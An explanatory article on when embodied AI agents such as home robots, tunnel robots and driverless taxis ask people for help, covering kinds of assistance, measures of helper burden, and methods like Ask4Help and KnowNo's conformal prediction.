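# When Robots Ask People for Help: Human Experts as a Backstop for Embodied AI Agents, and the Burden on Them

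## Why robots ask people for help, and what the help costs

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a real or simulated body, such as a household robot, a robot that explores tunnels, or a driverless taxi. These agents still meet situations they cannot handle, so their builders often keep a person available to help. The help makes an unreliable machine usable, but it takes the person's time and attention. How much it takes depends a good deal on when and how the machine asks.

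*Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot in a simulated home that is looking for a spray bottle and making no progress. It stops, and a red border on a person's screen signals that it needs help. The screen also shows the robot's camera picture, a view of the home from above and the name of the missing object. The person presses a few keys to turn the robot and move it forward, and from there it finds the bottle on its own.

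The robot in this scene is the agent. The expert is whoever or whatever answers it. Here that is a person at a keyboard, but it can also be a trained operator, the robot's owner, or, in many experiments, a planning program that already knows the shortest route. A program is convenient because it answers at once and never gets annoyed, but for the same reason researchers can't use it to learn what helping is like for a person. The assistance policy is the rule, written or learned, that decides when the agent asks and what kind of help it asks for. The fallback state is what the agent does while it waits, or if nobody answers.

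The fallback state hardly matters in a simulation, which can be paused until the expert presses a key. A robot can wait almost as safely in most living rooms, but less so on a street. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a handover in which a remote operator takes over only after the car has reached a safe state. The driverless-taxi company Waymo gives a similar account in *Fleet response* (2024), saying that its cars may stop even after a person has advised them, if their software rates stopping as the safest course. Stopping may well be right for the passenger but still leave the car blocking the road.

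### Kinds of help

The simplest help a person can give is a yes-or-no answer. When a Waymo car meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it can ask a person to confirm which lane the cones close off, and the car does all the driving. It takes a little more work to choose among several possible paths that the machine has worked out. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways to guide automated cars through road works, calls this method interactive path planning.

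To give a waypoint, the person has to work out a solution and mark a point on a map or camera image, and the machine finds its own way there. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses waypoints for a robot that explores tunnels. The operator looks at the obstacle blocking the robot and sets a point that leads around it. In a takeover, the person chooses the agent's movements directly, as the helper in the spray-bottle case did, and has to stay attentive for as long as the machine moves.

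Sometimes a robot needs physical help from a person. Waymo sends roadside staff to retrieve a car manually if it cannot resume driving. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with a faulty laser range sensor, which needs a bystander to fetch and fit a new one. Robots that are working properly can need physical help too. Hospital delivery robots cannot load, unload or clean themselves, so they need help on every trip from the staff they are supposed to relieve, as *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) observes.

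When a remote operator helps a self-driving vehicle by answering a question, making a choice or setting waypoints, engineers call it remote assistance, because the vehicle keeps driving itself. They call direct control from a distance remote driving. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) explains that remote assistance is appealing because the operator handles single events, usually short ones, and does not have to drive. Some methods fall between the two, such as drawing a path for the vehicle by dragging a mouse cursor.

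This order of effort is only rough. Saying yes takes one key press, but the person first has to check that yes is right, and at a dark junction that may take longer than dropping a waypoint in an empty tunnel. Help that is easier for the person to give also depends more on the agent. A request for confirmation saves work only if the agent already has a good candidate answer, and a menu of paths saves work only if one of the paths is good. If the agent can't propose a next step, the person has to steer.

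### Who decides when help begins

In a human-gated system, a person watches the agent and steps in when its behaviour looks wrong. In a robot-gated system, the assistance policy decides when the person should step in and sends them a request. The terms come from interactive imitation learning, a way of training robots in which a person occasionally takes control and the robot learns from the corrections.

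With human-gated help, the robot doesn't need to recognise when it is in trouble. A person can see it rolling towards a staircase or trying the same failed grasp for the fifth time; *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) names dangerous and repetitive states as the moments when the person corrects the robot. But nobody knows in advance when trouble will come, so the person has to watch constantly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, a paper on training robots with limited human time, object that this cannot scale to a few people supervising many robots. They add that the person must also judge when to hand control back, which they describe as unintuitive and unreliable.

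Robot-gated help leaves the person free between requests. Waymo's taxis work this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff do not continuously monitor cars; they answer specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. The weakness is that if the agent fails to detect a problem, it sends no request, and nobody is monitoring it to notice the problem.

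Some systems combine human supervision with alerts from the robot. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel exploration system, an operator supervises the mission and also receives alerts from the robot. The operator doesn't have to answer them, so they are more like hints about where to look than demands for help.

### What helping costs

Counting a robot's requests for help is the easiest way to measure the burden on people, and timing them is only slightly harder, but both measures leave out most of what makes the requests unwelcome.

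A request for help usually interrupts something. Siwek and Świetlicka note that the burden of an interruption depends on its timing and on the task it disrupts. For example, a call that reaches a nurse halfway through counting out tablets is more disruptive than the same call five minutes later. The burden also depends on the person. Singh and colleagues expect some users to be happy to give a robot feedback during the day and others to find the same requests highly disruptive.

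After the interruption, the helper has to work out where the robot is, what it was trying to do, and what it has already tried, unless they have been watching. If they were answering email instead, an answer they give in the first two seconds is probably a guess.

Standing ready is also a burden, even when nothing happens. An operator on call between requests can't fully commit to other work, and a human-gated supervisor can't do any other work. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, points out that a watching task that looks undemanding can carry an extremely high workload because of boredom.

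Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. Too many requests, or badly timed ones, frustrate operators and cause alert fatigue, in which people ignore alarms because there are so many. But Jiang and colleagues warn that infrequent requests can leave the operator less aware of the situation. A policy that halves the number of requests may therefore make operators slower to answer each remaining one.

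A common measure of how much an agent leans on its helper is the expert proportion. Singh and colleagues define it as the number of steps the expert chose, divided by all the steps in the run. It is simple and comparable across experiments, but it takes no account of how the expert's steps are spread out. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, an earlier paper by the same group as *ThriftyDAgger*, supply a formula that does:

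B = L × C + D

B is the expected burden on the person in one run, in units of the time one step takes. C is the number of times control switches between robot and person, in either direction. L is the time one switch takes, and D is the number of steps the person performs.

How the help is spread out can matter a lot. In an invented example, a robot takes 1,000 one-second steps, and a person chooses the action in 20 of them. One assistance policy hands over control once, for 20 steps in a row, while another hands over twenty times, for one step each time. Each switch takes the person ten seconds, either to drop other work and take in the scene or to find their place in that work again.

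| | One block of 20 steps | Twenty single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expert proportion | 2% | 2% |
| Requests | 1 | 20 |
| Switches of control | 2 | 40 |
| Time spent switching | 20 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Time spent choosing steps | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total burden | 40 seconds | 420 seconds |

The two policies take forty seconds and seven minutes of the helper's time, at the same expert proportion. The whole difference comes from L, the time spent switching. If switching were instant, the two policies would take the same amount of time. It is nearly instant for a planning program and for a person who never looks away, but that person has given the robot all 1,000 seconds. Singh and colleagues likewise argue that, for a helper already at the controls, giving two steps is about as much of a burden as giving one.

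The formula measures only time. It has no term for annoyance or for the hours between calls, and ten seconds taken from a coffee break count the same as ten seconds taken from the tablets.

### Asking the helpers: NASA-TLX

Researchers measure some of the remaining burden by asking the people who helped. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and her colleague Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s, originally for aviation. Hart describes workload as the cost to the human operator of doing what the job requires.

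The questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, performance (how well people think they did) and frustration. In NASA's manual, each scale is a line with 20 intervals, which yields a rating from 0 to 100. People then look at all 15 pairs of scales and pick the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, a version known as raw TLX.

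The questionnaire captures frustration and time pressure, which a count of steps would miss, but it has gaps that matter especially for people who help robots. Researchers have generally given it only after the task, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), although the manual also allows ratings during the task. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (2025), a critical review of its use in research on human–computer interaction, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues draw on earlier work to argue that a single rating mixes peak, average and accumulated workload in unknown proportions. Two helpers could therefore give the same rating even if one had a single dreadful minute and the other had an hour of mild nuisance.

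The questionnaire also omits fatigue. An earlier version had a scale for it, but NASA dropped it as irrelevant to workload. The omission matters little in a twenty-minute laboratory trial, but it might matter for an operator near the end of a night shift. None of the scales covers the work that the robot interrupted, either.

Comparing the scores also takes care. Babaei and colleagues argue that a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60, because equal steps on the scale do not represent equal steps in workload. What a person did just before can also affect their rating. And there is no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high; Hart thought in 2006 that the field was a long way from having one. So a drop from 60 to 50 is decent evidence that helpers found one policy easier than another, but very weak evidence that anyone could tolerate the easier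 one all day.

### When the backstop works

Human help is worth having only if the agent detects trouble in time, a person is free, and the answer is right and still applies when it arrives.

A robot has to detect that it needs help early enough for the help to make a difference. Jiang and colleagues observe that late requests can lead to long downtime or unrecoverable failure. Unfamiliar surroundings are one warning sign, but Hoque and colleagues argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that an agent also needs to watch for risk in familiar places. For example, a robot that checks only for unfamiliar situations would miss the risk of knocking something over on a crowded shelf where it has placed objects many times.

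Whether someone is free to help a robot depends partly on staffing and partly on timing. In Siwek and Świetlicka's hospital, a robot that sets out while every porter is busy will either interrupt somebody or wait at a door until somebody comes. One way around this is to schedule help in advance. 1X says its NEO home robot can get remote support from a company expert at scheduled times for chores it cannot yet do alone, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. Scheduling works for chores like laundry, but it doesn't help a robot that gets stuck at an unscheduled time. A company that shares a few operators among many robots relies on those robots rarely getting stuck at the same time.

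Whether the answer is right depends partly on the request. Ekpo and colleagues suggest that "Fetch the LiDAR sensor from the storage closet" is enough for a helper who knows what the part looks like and where the closet is, but a stranger may need a description and directions. Good answers can also become outdated. Waymo's cars keep processing sensor data while they wait for a reply and after they get one, because the scene around the car may have changed. Letting the machine check the advice gives some protection against an outdated or mistaken reply, but it may also reject a good one. Some problems, such as a broken wheel, can't be solved by sending the robot a waypoint or any other answer.

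If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the backstop would work about 86% of the time. But the conditions are probably not independent, because an event that confuses one robot can confuse others nearby at the same time, as when driverless taxis stalled during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025. Requests then arrive faster than people can take them, and the longer an answer takes, the more likely the scene is to have changed.

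## Ask4Help: learning when help is worth its price

A robot should ask for help when the help is likely to prevent a failure that would be worse than the interruption. To follow that rule, it needs a measure of how bad each would be. Singh and colleagues, who built the agent in the spray-bottle search, chose a number for each and trained a small neural network to weigh one against the other. Their 2022 system, Ask4Help, has scores that are now out of date, but the numbers it assigns to failure and interruption are simple enough to work through by hand.

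### A help network on a frozen agent

In 2022 the leading agents found the object they were looking for about half the time in RoboTHOR, a simulator of home interiors, and about 30% of the time in another simulator, Habitat. Singh and colleagues took an existing agent, Embodied CLIP, and studied how much a little help could improve its results.

At each step, Embodied CLIP turns the camera image into a list of numbers and uses them to update its memory state, a running record of the search so far. The agent uses this state to choose its next action: move ahead, turn left or right, look up or down, or end the search. A search succeeds if the agent ends it with the object in view and within a metre.

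Ask4Help adds a second, lighter network, the help network. At every step, it takes in the agent's memory state and outputs either "agent" or "expert". Embodied CLIP chooses the next action as usual if the output is "agent", and the expert chooses it otherwise. During training, the expert was a planning program.

Embodied CLIP's internal settings stay frozen while the help network trains. This reduces the computation needed for training and lets people add the help network to an agent they can't retrain, as long as they can read its memory state. Singh and colleagues trained Embodied CLIP on 45 simulated scenes and the help network on 15 others, then tested the pair in scenes that were new to both. When they trained the help network on six scenes instead of 15, the success rate dropped by only 2%.

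### The price of asking

The help network learns by reinforcement learning: it tries out choices, receives penalties, and shifts towards the choices that lose less. For object search, Singh and colleagues set three penalties:

- 10 for failing to find the object
- 1 for the first request in a run
- 0.01 for each step the expert takes

The first request carries the same penalty as a hundred expert steps. This is partly to discourage the network from asking at all in runs that the agent could finish alone, and partly because an extra step adds little work once a helper is at the controls.

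The penalties have no unit, but their ratios are easier to judge when converted to time. If a failed search is as bad for someone as losing ten minutes, then the first request is as bad as losing one minute, and each step is as bad as losing 0.6 seconds. These values are plausible for a person at home with nothing urgent to do.

A policy trained this way used 17 expert steps per run on average. Ignoring discounting (the usual practice of counting later penalties for less), that much help costs 1 + 17 × 0.01 = 1.17. A failure costs 10, so asking pays if

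10 × (rise in the chance of success) > 1.17

which means a rise of more than 11.7 percentage points. An agent with a 60% chance of finding the bottle alone and a 95% chance with help should ask. An agent with a 90% chance alone should keep going, because help can add at most ten points.

Most of the threshold comes from the agent asking at all. The number of expert steps adds little, raising it from 10.5 points for 5 steps to 15 points for 50.

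After the first request, the agent has already incurred the penalty of 1, and 20 more expert steps add only 0.2, so they are worthwhile for any gain above two points. The agent's own steps carry no penalty, however long it wanders. These penalties favour a policy that delays asking for as long as the agent might still succeed alone, and then lets the expert finish the job.

### One network for many users

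A penalty of 10 for failure won't suit everyone. Someone who works from home may prefer a robot that gives up quietly, while someone who can't get up to look for their medicine may want it to ask at the first sign of trouble. Singh and colleagues varied the failure penalty from 1 to 30 and kept the price of help fixed. The same 17 steps of help then have very different thresholds:

| Penalty for failure | Cost of 17 steps of help | Rise in the chance of success needed |
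|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 117 points, which is impossible |
| 10 | 1.17 | 11.7 points |
| 30 | 1.17 | 3.9 points |

When the penalty for failure is 1, even a single expert step incurs a larger penalty, 1.01, so a network that had learned these penalties perfectly would never ask for help.

Singh and colleagues trained a single help network to serve all these users. Training a separate network for each penalty would take more computation with every preference added. At the start of each training run, they drew a failure penalty at random, applied it for the whole run, and gave the network a code of 12 numbers representing that penalty. The network learned to behave differently under each code. After training, a user can pick a setting to make the robot ask for help more or less often, without retraining the network. For example, they could pick a low setting for working hours and a higher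 one for the evening.

It's less clear how people would know which setting they want. Few could say whether a lost spray bottle is a 6 or a 14, so they would probably have to try a setting for a few days and then adjust it. Singh and colleagues tested the settings against the planning program and did not have users choose between them.

### What the help achieved

Embodied CLIP's success rate in object search rose from 52% to 86% when it received help on 13% of its steps. At a setting that allowed help on 17% of steps, the rate exceeded 92%.

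Any help from a perfect planner will raise the score, so Ask4Help should be compared with simpler ways of allocating the same amount of help. A method that called the expert at random moments had to hand over 41% of steps to get above 90% success, more than twice as many as Ask4Help.

A less crude rival was a rule that Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019), in *Just Ask*, had devised for robots that follow spoken-style directions through a building. A navigation agent gives each possible next action a probability. The rule takes the two highest and has the agent ask if

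p(best action) − p(second-best action) < ε

where ε is a threshold that the designer picks. If ε is 0.1, an agent that gives "left" 45% and "ahead" 40% will ask, and one that gives "left" 90% will not. The rule needs no training, and a higher ε produces more questions.

Ask4Help had a higher success rate than this action-confidence rule at every level of help. When the expert was available for only 20 steps per run, Ask4Help's success rate was 70% and the rule's was 61%. The comparison slightly favoured the rule, because its copy of Embodied CLIP was trained on all the training scenes, while Ask4Help's copy was trained on three quarters of them.

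A likely explanation is that the rule uses only one step at a time. An agent that has circled the same kitchen for 200 steps may still be quite sure, at each step, which way to turn next. It may also be unsure which of two doors to take when both lead to the bottle and it needs no help. The probabilities may be unreliable too, which work on calibrated uncertainty addresses directly. The help network instead takes the agent's memory as input, which may hold signs of a long and fruitless search.

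The confidence rule did better in Chi and colleagues' own tests, which used written directions such as "walk straight, right before you reach the bed". Their agent succeeded 47% of the time alone and 81% with the rule, asking about two questions per run. An agent that had learned when to ask, with a penalty for each question, reached 73% with nearly as many questions. Directions tend to be ambiguous at particular junctions, and when a junction has two plausible doors, the agent gives two actions similar probabilities, which triggers the rule to ask. Learning a policy for when to ask is therefore not always worth the extra training.

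Singh and colleagues also tried Ask4Help on rearrangement, a harder task in which the agent sees a room as it is and as it should be, and must put the objects back. Embodied CLIP succeeded 7% of the time alone and 90.4% with help, but the expert chose 39% of the steps. For a similar result, the confidence rule needed the expert for 63% of steps, and random help needed the expert for 70%. Because the agent nearly always failed on its own, a simple failure penalty gave the help network too little to learn from, so they replaced it with a reward for progress.

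That is good evidence that Ask4Help chooses well when to ask for help, but much weaker evidence that the robot is useful. The expert working alone succeeded 92.8% of the time, so most of the skill behind the 90.4% success rate probably came from the expert. A person who has to choose two of every five moves might prefer to tidy the room without the robot.

The 13% for object search also needs careful reading, because it depends on how many steps the agent takes as well as how many the expert takes. The average run had 17 expert steps and 157 agent steps. In an extra experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced Embodied CLIP with an agent that moved at random and trained a new help network for it. That network handed over 99% of the steps, and the expert took 27 steps per run. An expert who did almost the whole job therefore took only 10 more steps than one who stepped in when Embodied CLIP got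 stuck. The comparison isn't exact, because the runs with the random agent failed more often and some of the runs with Embodied CLIP probably needed no help. But it suggests that the expert proportion is low partly because the agent wanders for so long before it asks. If the agent wandered twice as long and then needed the same 17 steps, the expert proportion would roughly halve, but the expert would do just as much work.

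### When people answer, and when the answers are wrong

Singh and colleagues also ran a trial with people, because a planning program that knows where everything is would make the robot unnecessary. Eleven members of their research organisation each helped with 10 to 15 searches, for a total of 131.

| Who helped in the 131 searches | Success | Expert proportion | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
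| Nobody | 55.7% | 0% | 184 |
| People | 81.6% | 12.3% | 211 |
| Planning program | 87.7% | 11.1% | 239 |

This result is encouraging because the help network had never worked with a person before. The gap between people and the planner is about eight searches out of 131, small enough that chance could account for a good part of it. Singh and colleagues also found that many of the failures happened because people ended the search when they could see the object on the screen but the robot was still more than a metre away. The benchmark counts these searches as failures, although they would satisfy someone who only wanted to know where the spray bottle was. But a robot that has to pick the bottle up does need to get closer, and a helper looking through its camera can easily misjudge the distance.

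Singh and colleagues then deliberately weakened the planner by replacing its correct action with a random one at a set probability. On the full set of test searches, success was 86% with the original planner and 82% when 40% of its actions were random. When 80% were random, success fell to 67% and the expert proportion rose from 11% to 21%, but the agent still did better than the 52% it achieved alone.

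Random errors are an easy test, though. A random wrong turn adds only a step or two, because the next correct action undoes it. People's mistakes tend to be consistent. Someone who mistakes the bathroom door for the kitchen door will steer towards the bathroom at every step until they notice, and asking them again before then won't help. The experiment supports the claim that Ask4Help tolerates random slips, but it doesn't show how the system copes with a helper who has misunderstood the scene.

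Chi and colleagues had tried a slightly more realistic kind of error, in which wrong answers tended to point close to the right direction. When 40% of answers were wrong, the success rate under the confidence rule fell from 81% to 56%, because the agent still asked roughly two questions per run regardless of the quality of the answers. The agent that had learned when to ask stayed at about 72%, but it more than doubled its questions, from 1.9 to 4.4 per run. Asking more when answers are bad helps the task but increases the burden on the helper.

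### When nobody answers

An agent that learns with a helper always available can come to depend on one. *Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) showed this with an agent that searched simulated kitchens for a target object and could ask whether it was in view. The reply marked the object's position in the camera image. In familiar kitchens with familiar objects, an agent trained without this option succeeded 35% of the time, and one trained with a teacher who always replied succeeded 71% of the time. When the teacher was absent, the second agent's success rate dropped to 5%.

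Zhang and colleagues fixed this by removing the teacher from some of the training runs and telling the agent when the teacher was absent. With the teacher present in 75% of runs, the agent succeeded 72% of the time with help and 34% without. But when both the kitchen and the object were new, it succeeded 9% of the time with the teacher present, compared with 26% for the agent that had always had a teacher in training.

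Without a helper, the Ask4Help robot should do about as well as it did before, roughly 52%, because Embodied CLIP learned to search before it had a helper and the help network left it unchanged. This assumes that the robot keeps searching when no help comes. If it stands still until somebody comes, its ability to search alone doesn't help.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment also suggests how often an agent will ask when the penalty for asking is small. Each question carried a penalty of 0.01, the same as any other step. With a teacher always present, 35% of the agent's actions in familiar kitchens were questions, and a person asked that often would soon stop answering. By the researchers' measure, 58% of those questions came when the agent should already have had a good idea of where the object was. They point out that the measure assumes a perfect memory, which the agent may not have had.

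### What the price leaves out

Singh and colleagues present Ask4Help as a way to make robots reliable with minimal help, and they show that it uses fewer expert steps than the alternatives. Their experiments provide little evidence about whether it is less of a burden on people, because they chose the penalties for using help themselves. In object search, the penalty for a first request equals the penalty for 100 expert steps. In rearrangement, it equals the penalty for 25 steps (0.5 for the first request and 0.02 per step). People may mind interruptions less when a robot is tidying up, but the researchers did not ask people about this.

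The trial with people didn't fill this gap. Singh and colleagues recorded success, path length and the share of expert steps, but not how long people took to respond or how they rated the workload. Later researchers reported both for a tunnel-exploring robot. The participants in Singh's trial had also set aside time for it, so it couldn't capture the burden of being interrupted, which the first-request penalty represents.

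Ask4Help also applies the initial penalty only once per run. If the agent takes back control and calls again, the second call adds only 0.01 per step. If switching control takes ten seconds each way and each step takes one second, 17 expert steps take a person 37 seconds in one block and 357 seconds if each step has its own call. The total penalty is 1.17 in both cases. That is reasonable if the helper stays at the screen after the first call, but then the robot takes up their attention for the rest of the run. A penalty for every handover would reflect the burden on the helper more accurately. It would be a small change to the reward, and it would encourage the network to group its requests.

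Freezing the agent also burdens the helper. Embodied CLIP can't learn from the help it gets, so it may ask again in the same state, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge is frustrating. If a clothes horse in the hallway confuses the robot on Monday, it will confuse it again on Tuesday, and the owner will have to put in as much effort as the first time.

Chi and colleagues had already tried to remedy this by letting their agent ask for help finding its way through new buildings, then training it further on the routes the answers produced. On different routes in the same buildings, with no more questions allowed, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that had practised there with computer-written directions. Learning from people's corrections has since become a field of its own, especially where operators look after many robots.

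### Help policies in 2025 and 2026

Agents have become much better at finding objects without help. A common test is now HM3D v2, a set of scanned homes in the Habitat simulator with six kinds of object to find. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) reports a 75.6% success rate for a model trained for navigation. *AECNav* (2026) reports 84.7% without any training for the task. In *CSG-Nav*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached 71.6% with compact models of about four billion parameters. These scores aren't directly comparable with Ask4Help's, which come from different homes and rules, but an agent that succeeds 52% of the time would no longer count as strong.

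The improvement is smaller when the range of objects is wider. On MP3D, an older set of scanned buildings with 21 kinds of object, AECNav's success rate was 51.3% and Chen and colleagues' was 44.3%. The Qwen model found 53.1% of objects when their names were new to it. By Ask4Help's reasoning, an agent that succeeds 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points from help, so calling somebody in every run would barely be worthwhile. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time could gain up to 50 points.

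Researchers have meanwhile moved from agents that ask for steps to agents that ask questions in words, often about what the user meant. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained an agent to fetch a particular cup when the instruction was only "bring the cup". It could ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, size and location, and a language model played the user. Unlike in Ask4Help, the agent needs help here, because searching can't reveal which cup the user has in mind. Agents trained without questions did hardly better than chance. The agent that could ask succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in new homes and 65.2% of tasks with new and harder kinds of ambiguity, but it asked about 2.6 times as many questions as the tasks required.

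Ramrakhya and colleagues also wanted to let users choose how often the robot asks, and found that it succeeded more often when allowed more questions. They trained a separate model for each question budget, which Ask4Help avoids with its preference code. But a budget such as "at most two extra questions" is easier for users to understand than a failure penalty.

*Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) brings back the penalty for asking questions, but in a different form. Each type of question has its own penalty: 0.103 for confirming that an object is the right one, 0.162 for asking which room to search, 0.182 for asking what the object looks like, and 0.240 for asking for directions. A successful run scores e^(−total penalty), so it scores 1 with no questions and 0.79 with one request for directions. A failed run scores 0.

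Ask4Help tests this on several existing agents. One of them asked 8.25 questions per run when asking carried no penalty and 3.44 when it did. Its success rate barely changed (26.7% without the penalty and 26.0% with it), so more than half of the questions it asked without the penalty were apparently useless.

Zhao and colleagues derived their prices from collections of written directions and descriptions, according to how much each kind of information helps to narrow down a search. The price therefore reflects how much the agent relied on its helper's knowledge, not how much effort the helper made, and the two can easily differ. Confirming that a cup is the right one has a lower price than saying that the cup is in the bedroom, even though the helper has to look at the robot's camera picture to confirm the cup and doesn't have to look at anything to name the room.

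The strongest results come from general-purpose models that decide when to ask. In *Ask to Evolve*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to navigation tools, including one that sends a question to a guide, but did not train it to ask. The model found the object in all 100 searches on HM3D v2, asking an average of two questions per search. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, still train a dedicated help policy for their tunnel robot, and this policy considers whether a person is likely to improve the outcome.

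The guide in Sheng and colleagues' simulated tests was a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, with access to the map, the robot's exact position and the shortest route. That access matters most at the end of a search. To succeed on HM3D v2, the agent had to stop within ten centimetres of an approved viewing position, and a guide with exact coordinates can correct errors on that scale. When the researchers ended each run at the agent's first question about whether it had arrived, success fell from 100% to 89%, and from 100% to 69% on a test with a wider range of objects. The people in the Ask4Help trial had trouble judging a distance of one metre, so a human guide would probably not have got the agent to 100%.

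Sheng and colleagues also ran 100 route-following tasks with and without questions. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 tasks without questions and all 100 with them. It also took shorter paths when it could ask, but it asked 166 questions, or about 12 for every extra success. It could ask up to ten questions per task without penalty. Ask4Help's penalties are 10 for a failure and 1 for the first request in a task, so avoiding 14 failures would reduce the total penalty by 140. If the agent asked in every task, the first requests alone would add 100, so the help would barely be worthwhile. With a failure penalty of 5, it would not be. An agent that could predict which 14 tasks it would fail could avoid the same failures by asking for help in only those tasks.

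The agent kept a record of places, pictures and past answers, which saved its guide some work later. When it repeated the 100 routes with questions switched off, it again completed all of them. In a small demonstration with a real robot, it found its way back to a room it had left earlier, but someone had closed the door, so it asked a person nearby to open it.

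## Robots that ask a question when their plan is uncertain

In *Just Ask*, the designer picks the threshold for the action-confidence rule, and the choice isn't tied to how often the robot will then be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) instead computes the threshold from a success rate that the user chooses. Its system, KnowNo, ran on Google's PaLM 2, a now long-outdated language model, but later robots still use KnowNo's method of deciding when to ask.

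The standard example is a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo turns the decision into a multiple-choice question. The language model writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list, and asks the model for the letter of the correct option. The model's probability for each letter is its confidence in that option. If only one option is plausible, the robot carries it out. If several are, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one.

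The method scores letters rather than whole sentences because a language model tends to give long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, whatever the sentences mean. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, the robot asked about every instruction with a vague number, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% of them when they scored letters.

### Conformal prediction

A model's confidence can't be taken at face value. It may give 90% to answers that turn out to be right 60% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects for this with a calibration set, a collection of examples with known answers. In KnowNo it works like this:

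1. Collect N situations like the ones the robot will meet, and label the correct option in each.
2. Give each situation a score: 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Here ε is the failure rate that the user will accept. Call this score q.
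4. In a new situation, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. Act if exactly one option is left. Otherwise, ask.

The "+ 1" counts the new situation. With 19 examples and a target of 85%, the position is 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the new situation comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 17 of those places it is no higher than q, so the correct option stays on the list with a probability of at least 85%. This holds regardless of the language model's quality.

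Suppose that the 17th score is 0.72, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.28. In this invented example, it hears a vague instruction and then a clear one:

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Plastic bowl beside the microwave | 0.12 | 0.04 |
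| Metal bowl beside the microwave | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The robot asks which bowl to use when given the vague instruction, which leaves two options, but acts on the clear one, which leaves only one. If the user wants 95% success, the threshold is instead set by the 19th score, which is the highest. If that score is 0.90, the threshold drops to 0.10, and the vague instruction leaves three options for the person to read, while the clear one still leaves one.

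For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues scored each calibration run by the lowest confidence the model assigned to the correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee covers

The 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets, so the result with any one set can be lower. Ren and colleagues collected 400 examples and made the threshold stricter, aiming for roughly 89% so that they could be 99% sure of reaching 85% with the set they had.

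The guarantee is also an average over situations. If four instructions in five are clear, a robot can reach 85% by getting all the clear ones right and only a quarter of the ambiguous ones. That robot would succeed much less often than the guarantee suggests for a user who often gives vague instructions. All mistakes also count equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as choosing the wrong piece of fruit.

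The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a robot that asked about everything would meet any target. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of the options they labelled, the plans still met the 85% target. But to make up for the weaker model, the robot needed human help with 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

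If the model's confidences are accurate, conformal prediction keeps the average list of options as short as possible, but it doesn't necessarily minimise how often the robot asks for help. A robot that is always left with two options asks every time. One that is left with one option half the time and three the other half has the same average but asks half as often, which is probably better for the person it interrupts. Ren and colleagues suggest minimising the number of interruptions as future work.

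The guarantee depends on several assumptions. New situations have to resemble the calibration set, and they may not if the robot moves to a new home. The robot has to recognise the objects and be able to carry out the chosen step. The person also has to answer correctly, an assumption researchers rarely examine. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found only 10 that modelled any uncertainty about the human partner.

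### KnowNo on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. They also tested it on a mobile robot that fetched, stored and threw away items in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Success without help | 38% | 51% |
| Success with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
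| How often it asked | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of tasks |

The kitchen robot fell short of its target success rate because of errors in its arm movements. It chose the right plan 87% of the time, but its movements worked only about 86% of the time, so its overall success rate was about 75% (0.87 × 0.86).

A simpler method adds up the options' confidences, from the most likely down, until the total passes a set level. When Ren and colleagues tuned it to produce plans as good as those from conformal prediction, the robot asked for help on 81% of kitchen tasks and 72% of sorting steps. With conformal prediction, it asked about 14 fewer questions per 100 tasks or steps. That reduction is useful, but the robot still interrupted two out of three kitchen tasks, which demands a lot of the person helping.

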